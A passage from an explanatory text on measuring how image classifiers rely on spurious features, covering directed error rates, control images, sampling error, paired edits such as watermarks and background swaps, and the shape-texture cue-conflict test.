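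The baseline changes when a feature is associated with more than one class. In the many-to-many version of Spawrious, two of the three wrong answers count as directed errors, so two thirds of errors would be directed if they were spread evenly across the wrong answers.

The directed error rate can be averaged with equal weight on each image or on each feature. Suppose water appears in 900 conflicting images with a directed error rate of 2 per cent, and a photographer's signature appears in 100 with a rate of 50 per cent. Pooling the images gives (18 + 50)/1,000 = 6.8 per cent, while averaging the two features' rates gives 26 per cent. The pooled rate estimates how often directed errors will occur if future images have the same mix of features. The average over features is better for comparing classifiers tested on sets with different mixes.

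Either average can hide differences between features. MaungMaung and colleagues tested two published sets of weights for the same ResNet-50 network on six classes of Spurious ImageNet, a collection by Neuhaus and colleagues with 75 pictures per class. With the older weights, the network labelled 60 per cent of the pictures for the hummingbird class as "hummingbird", compared with 37 per cent with the newer ones. For the freight car class, the rate rose from 73 to 89 per cent. The average over the six classes rose only from 65 to 69 per cent, which looks like a slight worsening, although the network relies much less on one feature and more on another with the newer weights.

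A matrix shows these differences. Its rows are the true classes, its columns are the features, and each cell gives the share of its images that the classifier assigns to the feature's class. The matrix below continues the invented bird example with the same group accuracies as before. The rates for waterbirds come from the earlier table of counts, and the rest are new.

| True class | Water (% called waterbird) | Forest (% called forest bird) | Sand (% called desert bird) |
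|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird | – | 35 | 22 |
| forest bird | 14 | – | 9 |
| desert bird | 12 | 35 | – |

The six cells average 21.2 per cent, out of a conflict error rate of 32 per cent. The columns average 13, 35 and 15.5 per cent, so these errors are by far the most common with the forest background. The rows matter too, because a feature may mislead the classifier only about classes that already resemble the class it is associated with.

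With 1,000 classes, such a matrix is too large to fill or read. Averaging over features can hide a single high rate. If 999 features have a directed error rate of 0.1 per cent and one has a rate of 60 per cent, the mean is 0.16 per cent. Reports should therefore give the maximum as well as the mean, and name the feature that produced the maximum.

*Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* narrows down a large matrix by flagging the pairs of classes whose confusion score is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all pairs. On a data set of everyday scenes with 80 classes, this flagged 178 of the 3,160 pairs. This relative threshold helps find which pairs to inspect first, but it will usually flag some even in an excellent classifier. The pairs are also unordered, so they don't distinguish violins classified as cellos from cellos classified as violins. A directed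 rate has to separate these two errors.

### Sampling error

A directed error rate of zero on a small sample is weak evidence that the true rate is near zero. If the true rate were 10 per cent, a sample of 30 images would contain no directed errors about 4 per cent of the time, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042. For 0 errors in 30 images, the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5 per cent. For 0 errors in n images, this limit is approximately 3/n, which gives 10 per cent for 30 images and 1 per cent for 300.

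The excess rate has sampling error from both groups of images. If the directed error rate is r₁ on n₁ images and the control rate is r₀ on n₀ images, the standard error of the difference is

√(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀).

With 1,000 control images, the standard error is about 1.6 points for classifier A and 0.9 points for B. The 95 per cent intervals are roughly 32 to 38 points for A and −1.7 to 1.9 points for B. The data therefore show that the feature adds at most about 2 points to B's directed errors, but not that it has no effect on them.

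These formulas assume that the images are independent. Ten crops of one photograph, or one bird pasted onto ten forest backgrounds, carry less information than ten separate photographs. Ravuru and Srivastava had the same problem with edited sentences. They had 55 usable edits for one feature, but because these came from only 27 original examples, they used 27 as the sample size.

The maximum needs particular care because, like WGA, the minimum over groups, it can be extreme by chance. Suppose that 1,000 features all have a true directed error rate of 1 per cent and that each has 50 test images. There is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one feature will have four or more directed errors, an observed rate of 8 per cent or higher. The simplest safeguard is to select the features with the highest rates on one half of the images and measure them again on the other half. If a feature's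 rate was high only by chance, it should fall back towards 1 per cent.

### A control without the feature

Ravuru and Srivastava use a directed error rate to decide which features deserve a more demanding test. In their main task, a network classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, words like "never" and "no" in the second sentence often accompany the label "contradiction". A network may not use these words, so they look at examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions. A network that relies on the negation will predict "contradiction" for these examples unusually often.

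"Unusually" means more often than when the feature is absent. The test compares r_present, the directed error rate on examples with the feature, with r_absent, a control rate on examples without it. The paper gives a formula only for r_present, but r_absent should also exclude examples whose true label is y_k. Otherwise, correct predictions of y_k would raise r_absent and hide the effect.

The test is a one-sided two-proportion z-test. If r is the rate in the two groups combined, then

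z = (r_present − r_absent) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)).

The test is one-sided because only an increase would suggest a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava set the threshold at p < 0.01, which requires z to be above about 2.33. With 1,000 control images each, classifier A is far above this threshold with z ≈ 20, while classifier B is below it with z ≈ 0.1 (p ≈ 0.46).

This calculation can also be used for image classifiers. For each example it uses the true label, the predicted label, and whether the feature is present, and an image classifier's table of counts contains all three. However, images differ from text in three ways that matter in practice.

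The first is how to detect the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava detect each feature with a short piece of code, such as a check for the word "never", which gives the same answer every time. For images, a person or another network has to label the background, and both make mistakes. If 10 per cent of the images in each group belong in the other but are otherwise typical, A's measured directed error rate is 32.5 per cent and its measured control rate is 4.5 per cent. The measured excess is then 28 points instead of 35. Random labelling errors therefore make a shortcut look weaker than it is.

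Ravuru and Srivastava also run their test on training examples. Image networks often fit their training sets almost perfectly, which leaves few or no errors to count, so the test should use held-out images.

The number of features may also be far larger than the ten per task that Ravuru and Srivastava screened. With 1,000 features and a significance threshold of 0.01, about ten harmless ones would pass by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at an earlier stage, to find features that correlate with a label. It limits the expected share of false findings among the features that pass, and would also suit a large screen of directed error rates. It is sensible to require a minimum excess as well, because for a classifier like B, even an excess of 0.3 points would pass with 100,000 images in each group.

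### Which images to use as the control

"Without the feature" can describe several sets of images. For the waterbirds in the invented example, subtracting the rates on plain grey backgrounds left an excess of 21 points. Subtracting the rates on water, the waterbirds' own background, leaves 26 points, because water helps the classifier avoid every wrong class. Using an equal mix of all the other backgrounds as the control for each background gives an excess of 23 points. The grey control isolates the effect of adding a misleading background, while the water control measures the whole change from a helpful background to a misleading one. Researchers should report which control they used.

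Yang and colleagues avoid the choice by comparing networks instead of images. They used NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and autumn. In each trial they removed every training image that showed a chosen context, then put back a few from a single target class, so that the context appeared in training only with that class. They then counted how many test images of the other classes in that context the network assigned to the target class. As a control, they made the same count, on the same test images, for networks trained without the restored images.

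In five of nine trials, ten added pictures produced a statistically significant change, although they made up less than 0.02 per cent of the training set. Both networks label the same test images, so differences in image difficulty can't distort the comparison. The method requires a second round of training, which is impossible for someone who has only the finished classifier. The results are raw counts that depend on the size of the test set, so they must be divided by the number of images before they can be compared with a rate from another benchmark.

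### What the screen lets through

In the main task, all ten features that Ravuru and Srivastava screened passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, which are language networks. In a stricter test, they had a language model rewrite each example to remove the feature without changing the correct label, then measured how far the network's probability for the associated label fell. This test confirmed nine features for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

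A failure to confirm a feature isn't always evidence that the network ignores it. The feature that failed for both networks was the combination of words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava take this result as consistent with the networks not using the feature. But removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 percentage points on average, more than twice the 3-point minimum they had set. It failed because the result was not statistically significant, and with only 27 pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. There is better evidence that RoBERTa ignores the three features that only BERT was found to use, because their effects on RoBERTa were below 3 points.

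Eight features passed the screen for a BERT network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, but the stricter test confirmed none of them. Removing the feature changed the probability by less than 1 percentage point on average. The features were words like "terrible" and "superb", which are part of what makes a review negative or positive, so they are closer to core features than to spurious ones. A positive review that contains "terrible" is probably also more mixed than most, so a network may misread it even without the word.

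The same thing can happen with photographs. Birds in a forest may be partly hidden by leaves or photographed from further away, and either could raise the excess rate. This is why the definition requires comparable images. Editing the background while keeping the bird fixed is a more direct way to get them.

### Class confusion as a rival explanation

A classifier can confuse two classes on any background. In the bird matrix, the classifier labels 35 per cent of waterbirds in the forest as forest birds, and the same share of desert birds in the forest. But suppose it also labels 28 per cent of desert birds on sand as forest birds, and only 3 per cent of waterbirds on water. Compared with each bird's own background, the forest then adds 32 percentage points for waterbirds and only 7 for desert birds. Most of the desert birds' directed errors would have happened anyway, because the classifier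 confuses desert birds with forest birds even on sand.

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) write that when low-performing models have to separate many similar classes, their errors "frequently stem from underfitting or class confusion". Underfitting means that the network has not learned the classes well enough. They built a tool that changes one visual feature at a time in generated pictures and records how the classifier responds. One of their test cases was a network that distinguishes 78 breeds of dog with 87.9 per cent accuracy.

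That is plausible, but they only suggest it in their discussion and did not measure it. For the dogs, they used a version of the tool that skips deciding whether a feature is relevant to the task, since that would need expert knowledge of breeds. They therefore have no figure for how many errors came from confusion and how many from shortcuts.

The dog network shows how badly assuming an even spread of errors can mislead when there are many classes. It misclassifies 12.1 per cent of the images, so an even spread over 77 wrong breeds would put about 0.16 per cent of the images in each. Any two breeds that look alike will be confused many times more often than this, and without a control every such pair would look like a shortcut.

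Even a control can fail if its mix of classes differs from that of the conflicting images. Suppose that snow is the spurious feature of "husky", but that a classifier ignores snow. It mistakes 30 per cent of malamutes, a similar breed, for huskies, but never mistakes chihuahuas for them. If the conflicting images in snow are 80 malamutes and 20 chihuahuas, the directed error rate is 24 per cent. If the control images without snow are 20 malamutes and 80 chihuahuas, the control rate is 6 per cent. The excess is 18 points and z is about 3.6, so snow would pass the screening test although it has no effect.

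The remedy is to make the comparison within each true class and only then take an average:

excess for j = Σ over y ≠ j of w_y × [P(ŷ = j | y, feature of j present) − P(ŷ = j | y, feature of j absent)],

where the weights w_y add up to one. In the snow example both differences are zero, and so is the excess. The price is that each class needs enough images of its own with and without the feature. Where those are too scarce, pooling similar breeds is better than pooling all of them.

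### Errors that the directed rate leaves out

A feature can also make a network predict a class other than the one the researcher had in mind. MaungMaung and colleagues found that one network labels some of the pictures in Spurious ImageNet "hummingbird" while another labels them "sulphur butterfly". If the second network has linked flowers with butterflies instead of hummingbirds, it still has a shortcut, even though its directed error rate for "hummingbird" is low.

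Comparing all the predictions with the control reveals errors towards third classes, which are neither the true class nor the one assumed to be associated with the feature. The rise in the conflict error rate over the control equals the excess directed error rate plus the rise in the rate of errors towards third classes. If the rise in third-class errors is large and mostly falls on one class, the feature may be associated with that class instead of the one assumed. If it is spread over many classes, the feature may be making the object harder to see.

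The directed error rate also misses errors that occur because a class's own feature is absent. Suppose a network predicts "waterbird" only when it detects both a waterbird's body and water, and otherwise chooses between the remaining classes using only the bird. It never classifies a forest bird on water as a waterbird, because the bird has the wrong body. It always misclassifies a waterbird in the forest, but it predicts "forest bird" no more often than it would on a grey background. The excess directed error rate is therefore zero for all three backgrounds, even though the network misclassifies every waterbird that is away from water. Detecting this shortcut requires comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on a neutral background.

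## Adding or swapping a spurious feature in test images

A photograph with a feature may differ in other ways from a separate photograph without it. A paired test avoids this problem by making one image from the other.

### The paired test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the classifier's prediction for a test image.
2. Make a copy of the image with one feature added or replaced, leaving everything else as it was.
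3. Record the prediction for the copy.
4. Repeat this for many images, and count how often the prediction changes and to which class.

If a bird is half hidden in the original, it is half hidden in the copy too, so the obstruction cannot explain a change in the prediction. The two sets also contain the same mix of classes, which rules out the error in the earlier snow example, where one set had more malamutes than the other.

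Pairing also reduces sampling error. Suppose someone shows a classifier the same 100 desert birds on sand and then in a forest, with these invented results:

| | "Forest bird" in the forest | Another label in the forest |
|---|---|---|
| "Forest bird" on sand | 27 | 1 |
| Another label on sand | 8 | 64 |

The share of birds labelled "forest bird" rises from 28 to 35 per cent. With two separate sets of 100 photographs, this 7-point difference would have a standard error of 6.6 points and could easily be due to chance. In a paired test, if the predictions for b of the n images switch to the feature's class and those for c images switch away from it, the excess directed error rate is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Here the standard error is only 2.9 points, because the 27 birds that the classifier mistakes for forest birds on both backgrounds cancel out in the difference.

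The images chosen for editing determine which harm the test measures. Adding a class's spurious feature to images of other classes measures false predictions of that class. Removing the feature from images of its own class measures errors caused by its absence. Replacing one class's background with another's does both at once, so separating the two effects requires a third copy of each image with a neutral background.

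### Congruent, incongruent and neutral test sets

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, made all three kinds of copy. They trained a separate two-class network for each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. To 30 per cent of the training images they added either a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, or a faint noise pattern over the whole image, different for each class.

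They then made three versions of the same test images:

- In the congruent set, every image has the feature of its own class.
- In the incongruent set, every image has the feature of the other class.
- In the neutral set, the images are unedited.

The drop in accuracy from the congruent set to the neutral set measures how much the feature helps the network, and the drop from the neutral set to the incongruent set measures how much the wrong feature misleads it. With only two classes, the second drop equals the excess directed error rate. After ordinary training, accuracy was very high on the congruent set and low on the incongruent set. Dagaev and colleagues also tried a training method that gives less weight to images that a very small network can already classify. Accuracy was then similarly high on all three sets, as expected from a network that makes little use of the planted feature.

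A method could also narrow the gaps between the three accuracies by making the classifier worse on every set. To guard against this, Dagaev and colleagues add the change in accuracy on the incongruent set to the change on the neutral set. The change on the neutral set is negative if the method damages ordinary recognition. They measure both changes in logits, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. On this scale, a rise from 98 to 99 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 67 per cent, because both roughly halve the odds of an error.

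Neutral images were common in these networks' training data, where 70 per cent of images had no planted feature. Unedited images are less neutral when the feature is present throughout training. In another experiment, a network trained on coloured digits scored 99.9 per cent on coloured test digits and 38.4 per cent on ordinary ones. The unfamiliar look of digits without colour could explain some of that drop, but it was probably not the main cause, because a network trained on ordinary digits lost only 2.7 points on coloured ones.

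With more than two classes, each image has several possible incongruent copies, one for every other class that has its own spurious feature. A test set with 50,000 images and 1,000 classes could have almost 50 million such copies, so the tester has to choose one wrong feature at random for each image or study only a few features.

### The spurious score

Yang and colleagues studied a single planted feature and measured its effect on predicted probabilities instead of predicted labels. They describe an earlier case in which a training set contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The resulting classifier assigned a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to all images with pink backgrounds. Such an increase can occur without changing the predicted label.

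Let f_j(x) be the probability that the network gives to class j for image x, and let x′ be the same image with class j's feature added. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

f_j(x′) − f_j(x) > ε,

where the threshold ε is one divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, the probability must therefore rise by more than 0.1.

Yang and colleagues experimented on three ten-class data sets: handwritten digits, items of clothing, and CIFAR-10. They added a fixed pattern to between zero and several thousand training images of one class, then compared the spurious scores of the resulting networks. When the pattern was strong noise covering the whole image, adding it to one to three of the 50,000 or 60,000 training images was enough to raise the score significantly. Noise patterns spread over the image generally gave higher scores than small local patterns. Accuracy on unedited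 test images hardly changed, staying between 87.6 and 89.3 per cent for all the CIFAR-10 networks, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

Accuracy on edited images of the other classes responded later, dropping further at around 10 to 100 planted examples. One likely reason is that a rise in probability from 0.02 to 0.15 counts towards the spurious score but usually doesn't change the predicted label. The score is therefore sensitive to weak shortcuts, but it can be high even when a shortcut causes few errors.

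Unlike the excess directed error rate, the score also includes images of class j, where a higher probability for j is correct. It ignores images whose probability for j falls, while the excess rate subtracts switches away from j.

Scores are hard to compare between tasks because the threshold depends on the number of classes. With two classes the threshold is 0.5, so an increase in probability from 0.3 to 0.7 does not count even though it changes the predicted label. With a thousand classes it is 0.001, so an increase from 0.001 to 0.003 counts even though it would almost never change the label. Yang and colleagues report similar conclusions with other thresholds, but their networks all had ten classes. Comparing tasks with different numbers of classes would require a fixed threshold or the average change in probability.

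### Moving a patch from dogs to ships

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, varied how often a spurious feature appeared with a class. Using the dog, ship and automobile classes from CIFAR-10, they added a coloured square to the lower right corner of some of the training images of dogs. They varied the fraction of dog images with the square from none to all in 17 settings, and trained a small network from scratch for each. At test time, they added the same square to the ships and left the dogs unchanged.

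This design measures two harms separately. Accuracy on patched ships shows whether the patch makes the network label images of another class as "dog", and accuracy on unpatched dogs shows whether it still recognises dogs without the patch. As the fraction of training dogs with the patch rose, accuracy fell on both, but much sooner on the patched ships. The network continued to recognise unpatched dogs until nearly all the training dogs had the patch.

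This difference comes from the training data. At any patch fraction above zero, every training image with the patch shows a dog, so the patch is perfect evidence for "dog". Its absence is much weaker evidence against "dog", because the network still has to classify the unpatched training dogs correctly. A researcher who tested only dogs without the patch could therefore conclude that the network had not learned the shortcut, even though adding the patch to images of ships would make it misclassify them.

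Bacha and George describe the patched ships as increasingly misclassified as dogs, but they report accuracy, so some of the errors could be other classes, such as "automobile". The network trained without patches is a useful control because it had no chance to associate the patch with dogs. If it also does worse on patched ships than on ordinary ones, that part of the drop in accuracy comes from the patch covering or disturbing the picture.

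### Attack success rate

Security researchers measure something similar when they study backdoor attacks. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some training images and labels them all as a chosen target class. The trained network should then predict the target class whenever the trigger is present, and otherwise work normally. The attack success rate is usually the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class t:

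attack success rate = P(ŷ = t | trigger present).

The attack success rate has the same form as the directed error rate if the test excludes images whose true class is t. If the test includes them, correct predictions on those images count as successful attacks. A perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would then have an attack success rate of 10 per cent on a balanced ten-class test, but only 0.1 per cent on a balanced thousand-class test, so the mistake matters most when there are few classes.

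The trigger can also be an ordinary object. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched photo collections for objects that often appear together, such as jeans and a guitar, and relabelled the images to make one object a trigger. They report clean accuracy (accuracy on images without the trigger) and trigger accuracy (the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class). On data from one collection, clean accuracy was 72 per cent and trigger accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 79 per cent and 0 per cent for networks trained without the backdoor.

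The trigger was already in the photographs, so the test images needed no editing, but the images with and without it are different pictures rather than pairs. The networks without the backdoor serve as the control instead. Their trigger accuracy of 0 per cent is a little surprising, because a 21 per cent error rate spread evenly over nine wrong classes would put about 2 per cent of images in each.

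A high attack success rate does not show that networks would learn an ordinary shortcut equally well. Backdoor attacks use wrong training labels, which teach the network to let the trigger override the object. In ordinary shortcut learning, the object and the cue agree in most training images, and the labels are correct.

### A watermark over a thousand classes

Li and colleagues released a second test, ImageNet-W, with the car data set UrbanCars. It is based on a shortcut they found in ImageNet. Many training images of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. To make ImageNet-W, they added a semi-transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, to the centre of every validation image in all 1,000 classes.

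Adding the watermark reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. The average drop across the models tested was 10.7 points. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so these results are better evidence of how the metrics behave than of how much current models rely on watermarks.

The test has two main metrics. One is the change in accuracy over all classes. The other, the Carton Gap, is the accuracy on carton images with the watermark minus the accuracy on the same images without it:

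Carton Gap = P(ŷ = carton | y = carton, watermark) − P(ŷ = carton | y = carton, no watermark).

The Carton Gap counts correct answers that the classifier gives only when the watermark is present. It shows that the watermark pushes predictions towards "carton", but not how many images of other things the classifier labels as cartons. A directed error rate would measure that, using images with y ≠ carton.

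Li and colleagues also report the average rise in the probability of "carton" over all validation images. This average is closer to an excess directed error rate, because 99.9 per cent of those images show something other than a carton. The table compares the three measures for four models. CutMix is a training method that pastes pieces of one image into another, MAE is a large network that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and CLIP learned from images with captions.

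| Model | Drop in accuracy (points) | Rise in average "carton" probability (points) | Carton Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.7 | 7.56 | 40 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 14.8 | 1.92 | 22 |
| MAE (ViT-H/14) | 3.5 | 0.43 | 30 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 4.4 | 0.01 | 12 |

The metrics rank the models differently. MAE has a larger Carton Gap than the CutMix network but loses far less accuracy. A plausible explanation is that a model already gives "carton" a fairly high score on carton images, so a small increase is enough to change its prediction, while a picture of an ostrich needs a much larger one.

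Most of ResNet-50's lost accuracy may not be due to "carton" predictions. If they accounted for the whole 26.7-point drop, the average "carton" probability in the images the network labels "carton" would have to be less than about 29 per cent. That is possible with a thousand classes, but it seems low. Counting the "carton" labels on images of other classes would show whether this is so. CLIP's probabilities are a poor guide to its labels, since its accuracy on carton images rose by 12 points while their average "carton" probability rose by only 1.75.

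The Carton Gap also has a large sampling error. The validation set has only 50 images per class, so ResNet-50's gap of 40 points is a net gain of 20 images. Even if no carton image switched the other way, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 26 to 54 points. Li and colleagues repeated the test on a newer set of photographs with only ten carton images. The Carton Gap there was 70 points for ResNet-50 and zero for this CLIP model.

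### Errors caused by the edit itself

A watermark across the middle of a picture covers part of the object, and it may confuse a network that has never seen one. Pairing does not remove this problem, because the watermark is exactly what differs between the two images. One remedy is a sham edit, which disturbs the picture in a similar way without adding the spurious feature. Li and colleagues came close to this when they tested ResNet-50 with other watermark texts:

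| Watermark text | Drop in accuracy (points) | Carton Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | 26.6 | 40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | 12.3 | 34 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | 7.8 | 4 |
| English, "shortcut" | 6.4 | 8 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | 6.1 | 22 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | 2.7 | 18 |

The English and Arabic watermarks lower accuracy by 6 to 8 points but have little effect on carton images, so most of that loss probably comes from disturbing the picture. The Japanese watermark lowers accuracy less but has a larger Carton Gap, perhaps because it looks more like the watermarks on the training cartons. The comparison is imperfect because complex characters also cover more of the picture than simple ones. Li and colleagues chose the first text partly because its gaps were larger, so the 26.7-point drop is close to the worst case among the texts they tried.

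Retraining gives a second estimate of how much covering the object lowers accuracy. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 with random watermarks on images of all classes shrank the drop from 25.4 to 5.8 points. The remaining drop is close to the one from the English watermark, which suggests that covering the object alone lowers accuracy by roughly 6 points. But the Carton Gap was still 14 points, so the shortcut may account for some of the remaining drop.

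Another remedy is to apply the same edit to a network trained on data without the shortcut. Yang and colleagues found that their patterns, especially the strong noise pattern, lowered accuracy on edited images even when no examples had been planted in the training data. Only the further drop in a network trained with planted examples can count as evidence of a shortcut. Like their control for natural photographs, this one requires a second round of training.

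Counting directed errors also helps separate this damage from a shortcut, unless the damage favours the same class. For example, a network that had never seen a watermark might still classify a picture with a large pale rectangle over it as a carton.

### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

When the spurious feature is the background, swapping it means cutting out the object and pasting it onto a new background, which can leave sharp outlines and mismatched lighting. ImageNet-9, a test set with nine broad classes taken from ImageNet, deals with this by editing both images in the comparison. The Mixed-Same version puts the object on a background from another image of its own class, while the Mixed-Rand version uses a background from a random class. The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions contain pasted objects, so most of the accuracy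 lost to pasting should cancel out.

Li and colleagues measured a gap of 5.2 points for a ResNet-50. Pre-training on more images did not always reduce it. One transformer architecture had a gap of 5.4 points after ordinary training on ImageNet, but 10.4 points after pre-training on 3.6 billion other images and then training only the last layer on ImageNet. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 81.1 and 81.9 per cent.

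Like group accuracy, the gap counts every error and combines the two harms. If the random class can be any of the nine, about one in nine Mixed-Rand images has a background from its own class. Only the other eight ninths would have conflicting backgrounds, so a gap of 5.2 points would correspond to about 5.8 points on those images. Whoever makes the images knows the class of each background, so measuring a directed error rate would need no extra labelling.

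Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added watermarks to this test in *MiMu*. They trained networks on five versions of the ImageNet-9 training images: objects alone, with backgrounds, with watermarks, with backgrounds and one watermark, and with backgrounds and two watermarks. Their test images had a random background, a watermark belonging to another class, or both. The watermarks varied in font, size and position.

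The network trained on objects alone did best overall, followed by the one trained with watermarks, then those trained with both features, and finally the one trained with backgrounds. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the background is a strong shortcut and the watermark a weak one. That difference may depend on how the watermarks were designed. Varying their font, size and position makes them more realistic, but probably also harder to learn than a mark that always looks the same.

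### Planted and natural features

Researchers who add a spurious feature themselves know how often it appears. Bacha and George knew exactly what fraction of dog images had the patch, so they could check whether a measure of shortcut use rose with that fraction. With a natural background, nobody knows in advance how strongly the network should rely on it, so it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a weak shortcut or a poor metric.

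But planted features may be much easier to learn than natural ones. A coloured square looks the same in every image, while water can be blue, grey or green, calm or rough. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, one to three examples of a strong noise pattern were enough to raise the spurious score in every case they highlight. In their NICO++ trials, ten photographs showing a natural context had a significant effect only about half the time. The two results use different metrics, data sets and networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that planted patterns can exaggerate how quickly networks learn ordinary shortcuts.

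The choice of planted feature can also favour a particular training method. The method that Dagaev and colleagues tested assumes that shortcuts are simple enough for a very small network to learn, and a red or blue line in a fixed position fits that assumption. A natural shortcut, such as a kitchen behind a person, may be too complex for the small network, and the method would then not give those images less weight.

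An experiment that plants a spurious feature in the training data mainly tests the training procedure, by showing what it can learn when a convenient cue is available. Testing what an existing classifier learned from its own data requires a feature that already accompanied a class in that data. ImageNet-W meets this requirement because the watermarks were already in the training set, although the text it adds to test images is artificial.

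## Images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another

A tester can add or replace a watermark or background without touching the object. A texture such as an elephant's wrinkled skin is part of the object's surface, so testing it means repainting the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this with style transfer in their cue-conflict test of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters. A cat repainted with elephant skin still has the outline of a cat. A classifier that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture.

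### The original test

The test has 16 broad classes, such as bear, bottle, car and elephant. The shapes come from 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten per class. The textures come from 48 pictures, three per class. For animals these mostly show skin or fur, and for manufactured objects they show many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, five for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of shape class and texture class. The analysis excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same class, which leaves 1,200 conflicting images. Each texture picture appears in about 27 of the 1,280 images, so the images are far from independent.

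The networks choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so their answers have to be converted to the 16 broad classes. Geirhos and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to count "tabby cat" as "cat". *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) averages the probabilities of the narrow classes within each broad class. Averaging prevents a broad class from winning just because it contains many narrow ones, but it can also override a confident answer. If a network gives 90 per cent to one narrow class in a broad class of 100, and 4 per cent to one in a broad class of two, the averages are 0.9 and 2 per cent, and the second broad class wins. Retraining the last layer with 16 outputs would avoid the conversion, but it could change how much the network relies on each feature.

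Ten people classified the same images after seeing each for a fraction of a second. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. For four CNNs trained on ImageNet, the figure was 42.9 per cent (AlexNet), 31.2 per cent (GoogLeNet), 22.1 per cent (ResNet-50) and 17.2 per cent (VGG-16).

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer had given every picture the look of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer indicated the class, and the network's shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent. They concluded that the preference for texture comes from the training data rather than the network's design.

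Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used the test in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, and give 20 to 40 per cent as the typical shape bias of neural networks. They trained a ResNet-50 on images that started blurred, faint and short of colour and gradually became clearer, imitating the development of human sight. The version that most favoured shape scored 90 to 94 per cent, depending on the training set.

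### What the shape-bias formula leaves out

These percentages are values of the shape bias:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions).

The denominator excludes images that the classifier assigned to a third class. The table shows results for three invented classifiers on the 1,200 conflicting images.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
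| Shape decisions | 300 | 900 | 75 |
| Texture decisions | 100 | 300 | 75 |
| Neither | 800 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Shape bias | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Share of images on which it follows texture | 8.3% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

A and B have the same shape bias, but B chooses the texture class three times as often, on 23.4 per cent of all 1,280 images compared with 7.8 per cent for A. If texture counts as the spurious feature, this percentage is the directed error rate. A shape bias of 50 per cent can mean that a classifier relies equally on shape and texture, but random guessing, which uses neither, gives the same value.

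Shape bias can also rise while a classifier gets worse at recognising shapes. If shape decisions fall from 300 to 200 and texture decisions from 300 to 50, shape bias rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a similar pattern as they reduced the precision of the numbers stored in ResNets from 32 bits to 2. Shape bias rose while ImageNet accuracy fell. Responses to shape and texture, measured separately, both fell. Shape bias may have risen because the networks' answers became more like random guesses, which moves a low shape bias up towards 50 per cent.

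Restricting the answers to 16 classes also changes the measured shape bias. Kim and colleagues found that, with this restriction, CNNs trained on ImageNet gave the shape class for an average of 20 per cent of the images and the texture class for 30 per cent. With all 1,000 classes available, the figures were 4 and 21 per cent. Dividing the shape figure by the sum of the two gives a shape bias of about 40 per cent with 16 classes and 16 per cent with 1,000, for the same networks and images. About half of the answers match neither cue with 16 classes, and about three quarters match neither with 1,000.

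### Are the two cues clear and separate?

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in such images. The participants named the shape correctly 78 per cent of the time and the texture only 42 per cent. People may therefore choose the shape partly because they cannot tell what the texture is.

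A rough calculation suggests this explains only part of the human result. Suppose a person recognises the shape in 78 per cent of images and the texture in 42 per cent, independently, and picks one at random when both are recognisable. Their shape bias would be about 71 per cent, well below the 96 per cent people actually scored.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three other objections to the images and the procedure:

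- The transferred texture also carries colour and small pieces of shape, such as parts of chairs in a "chair" texture.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

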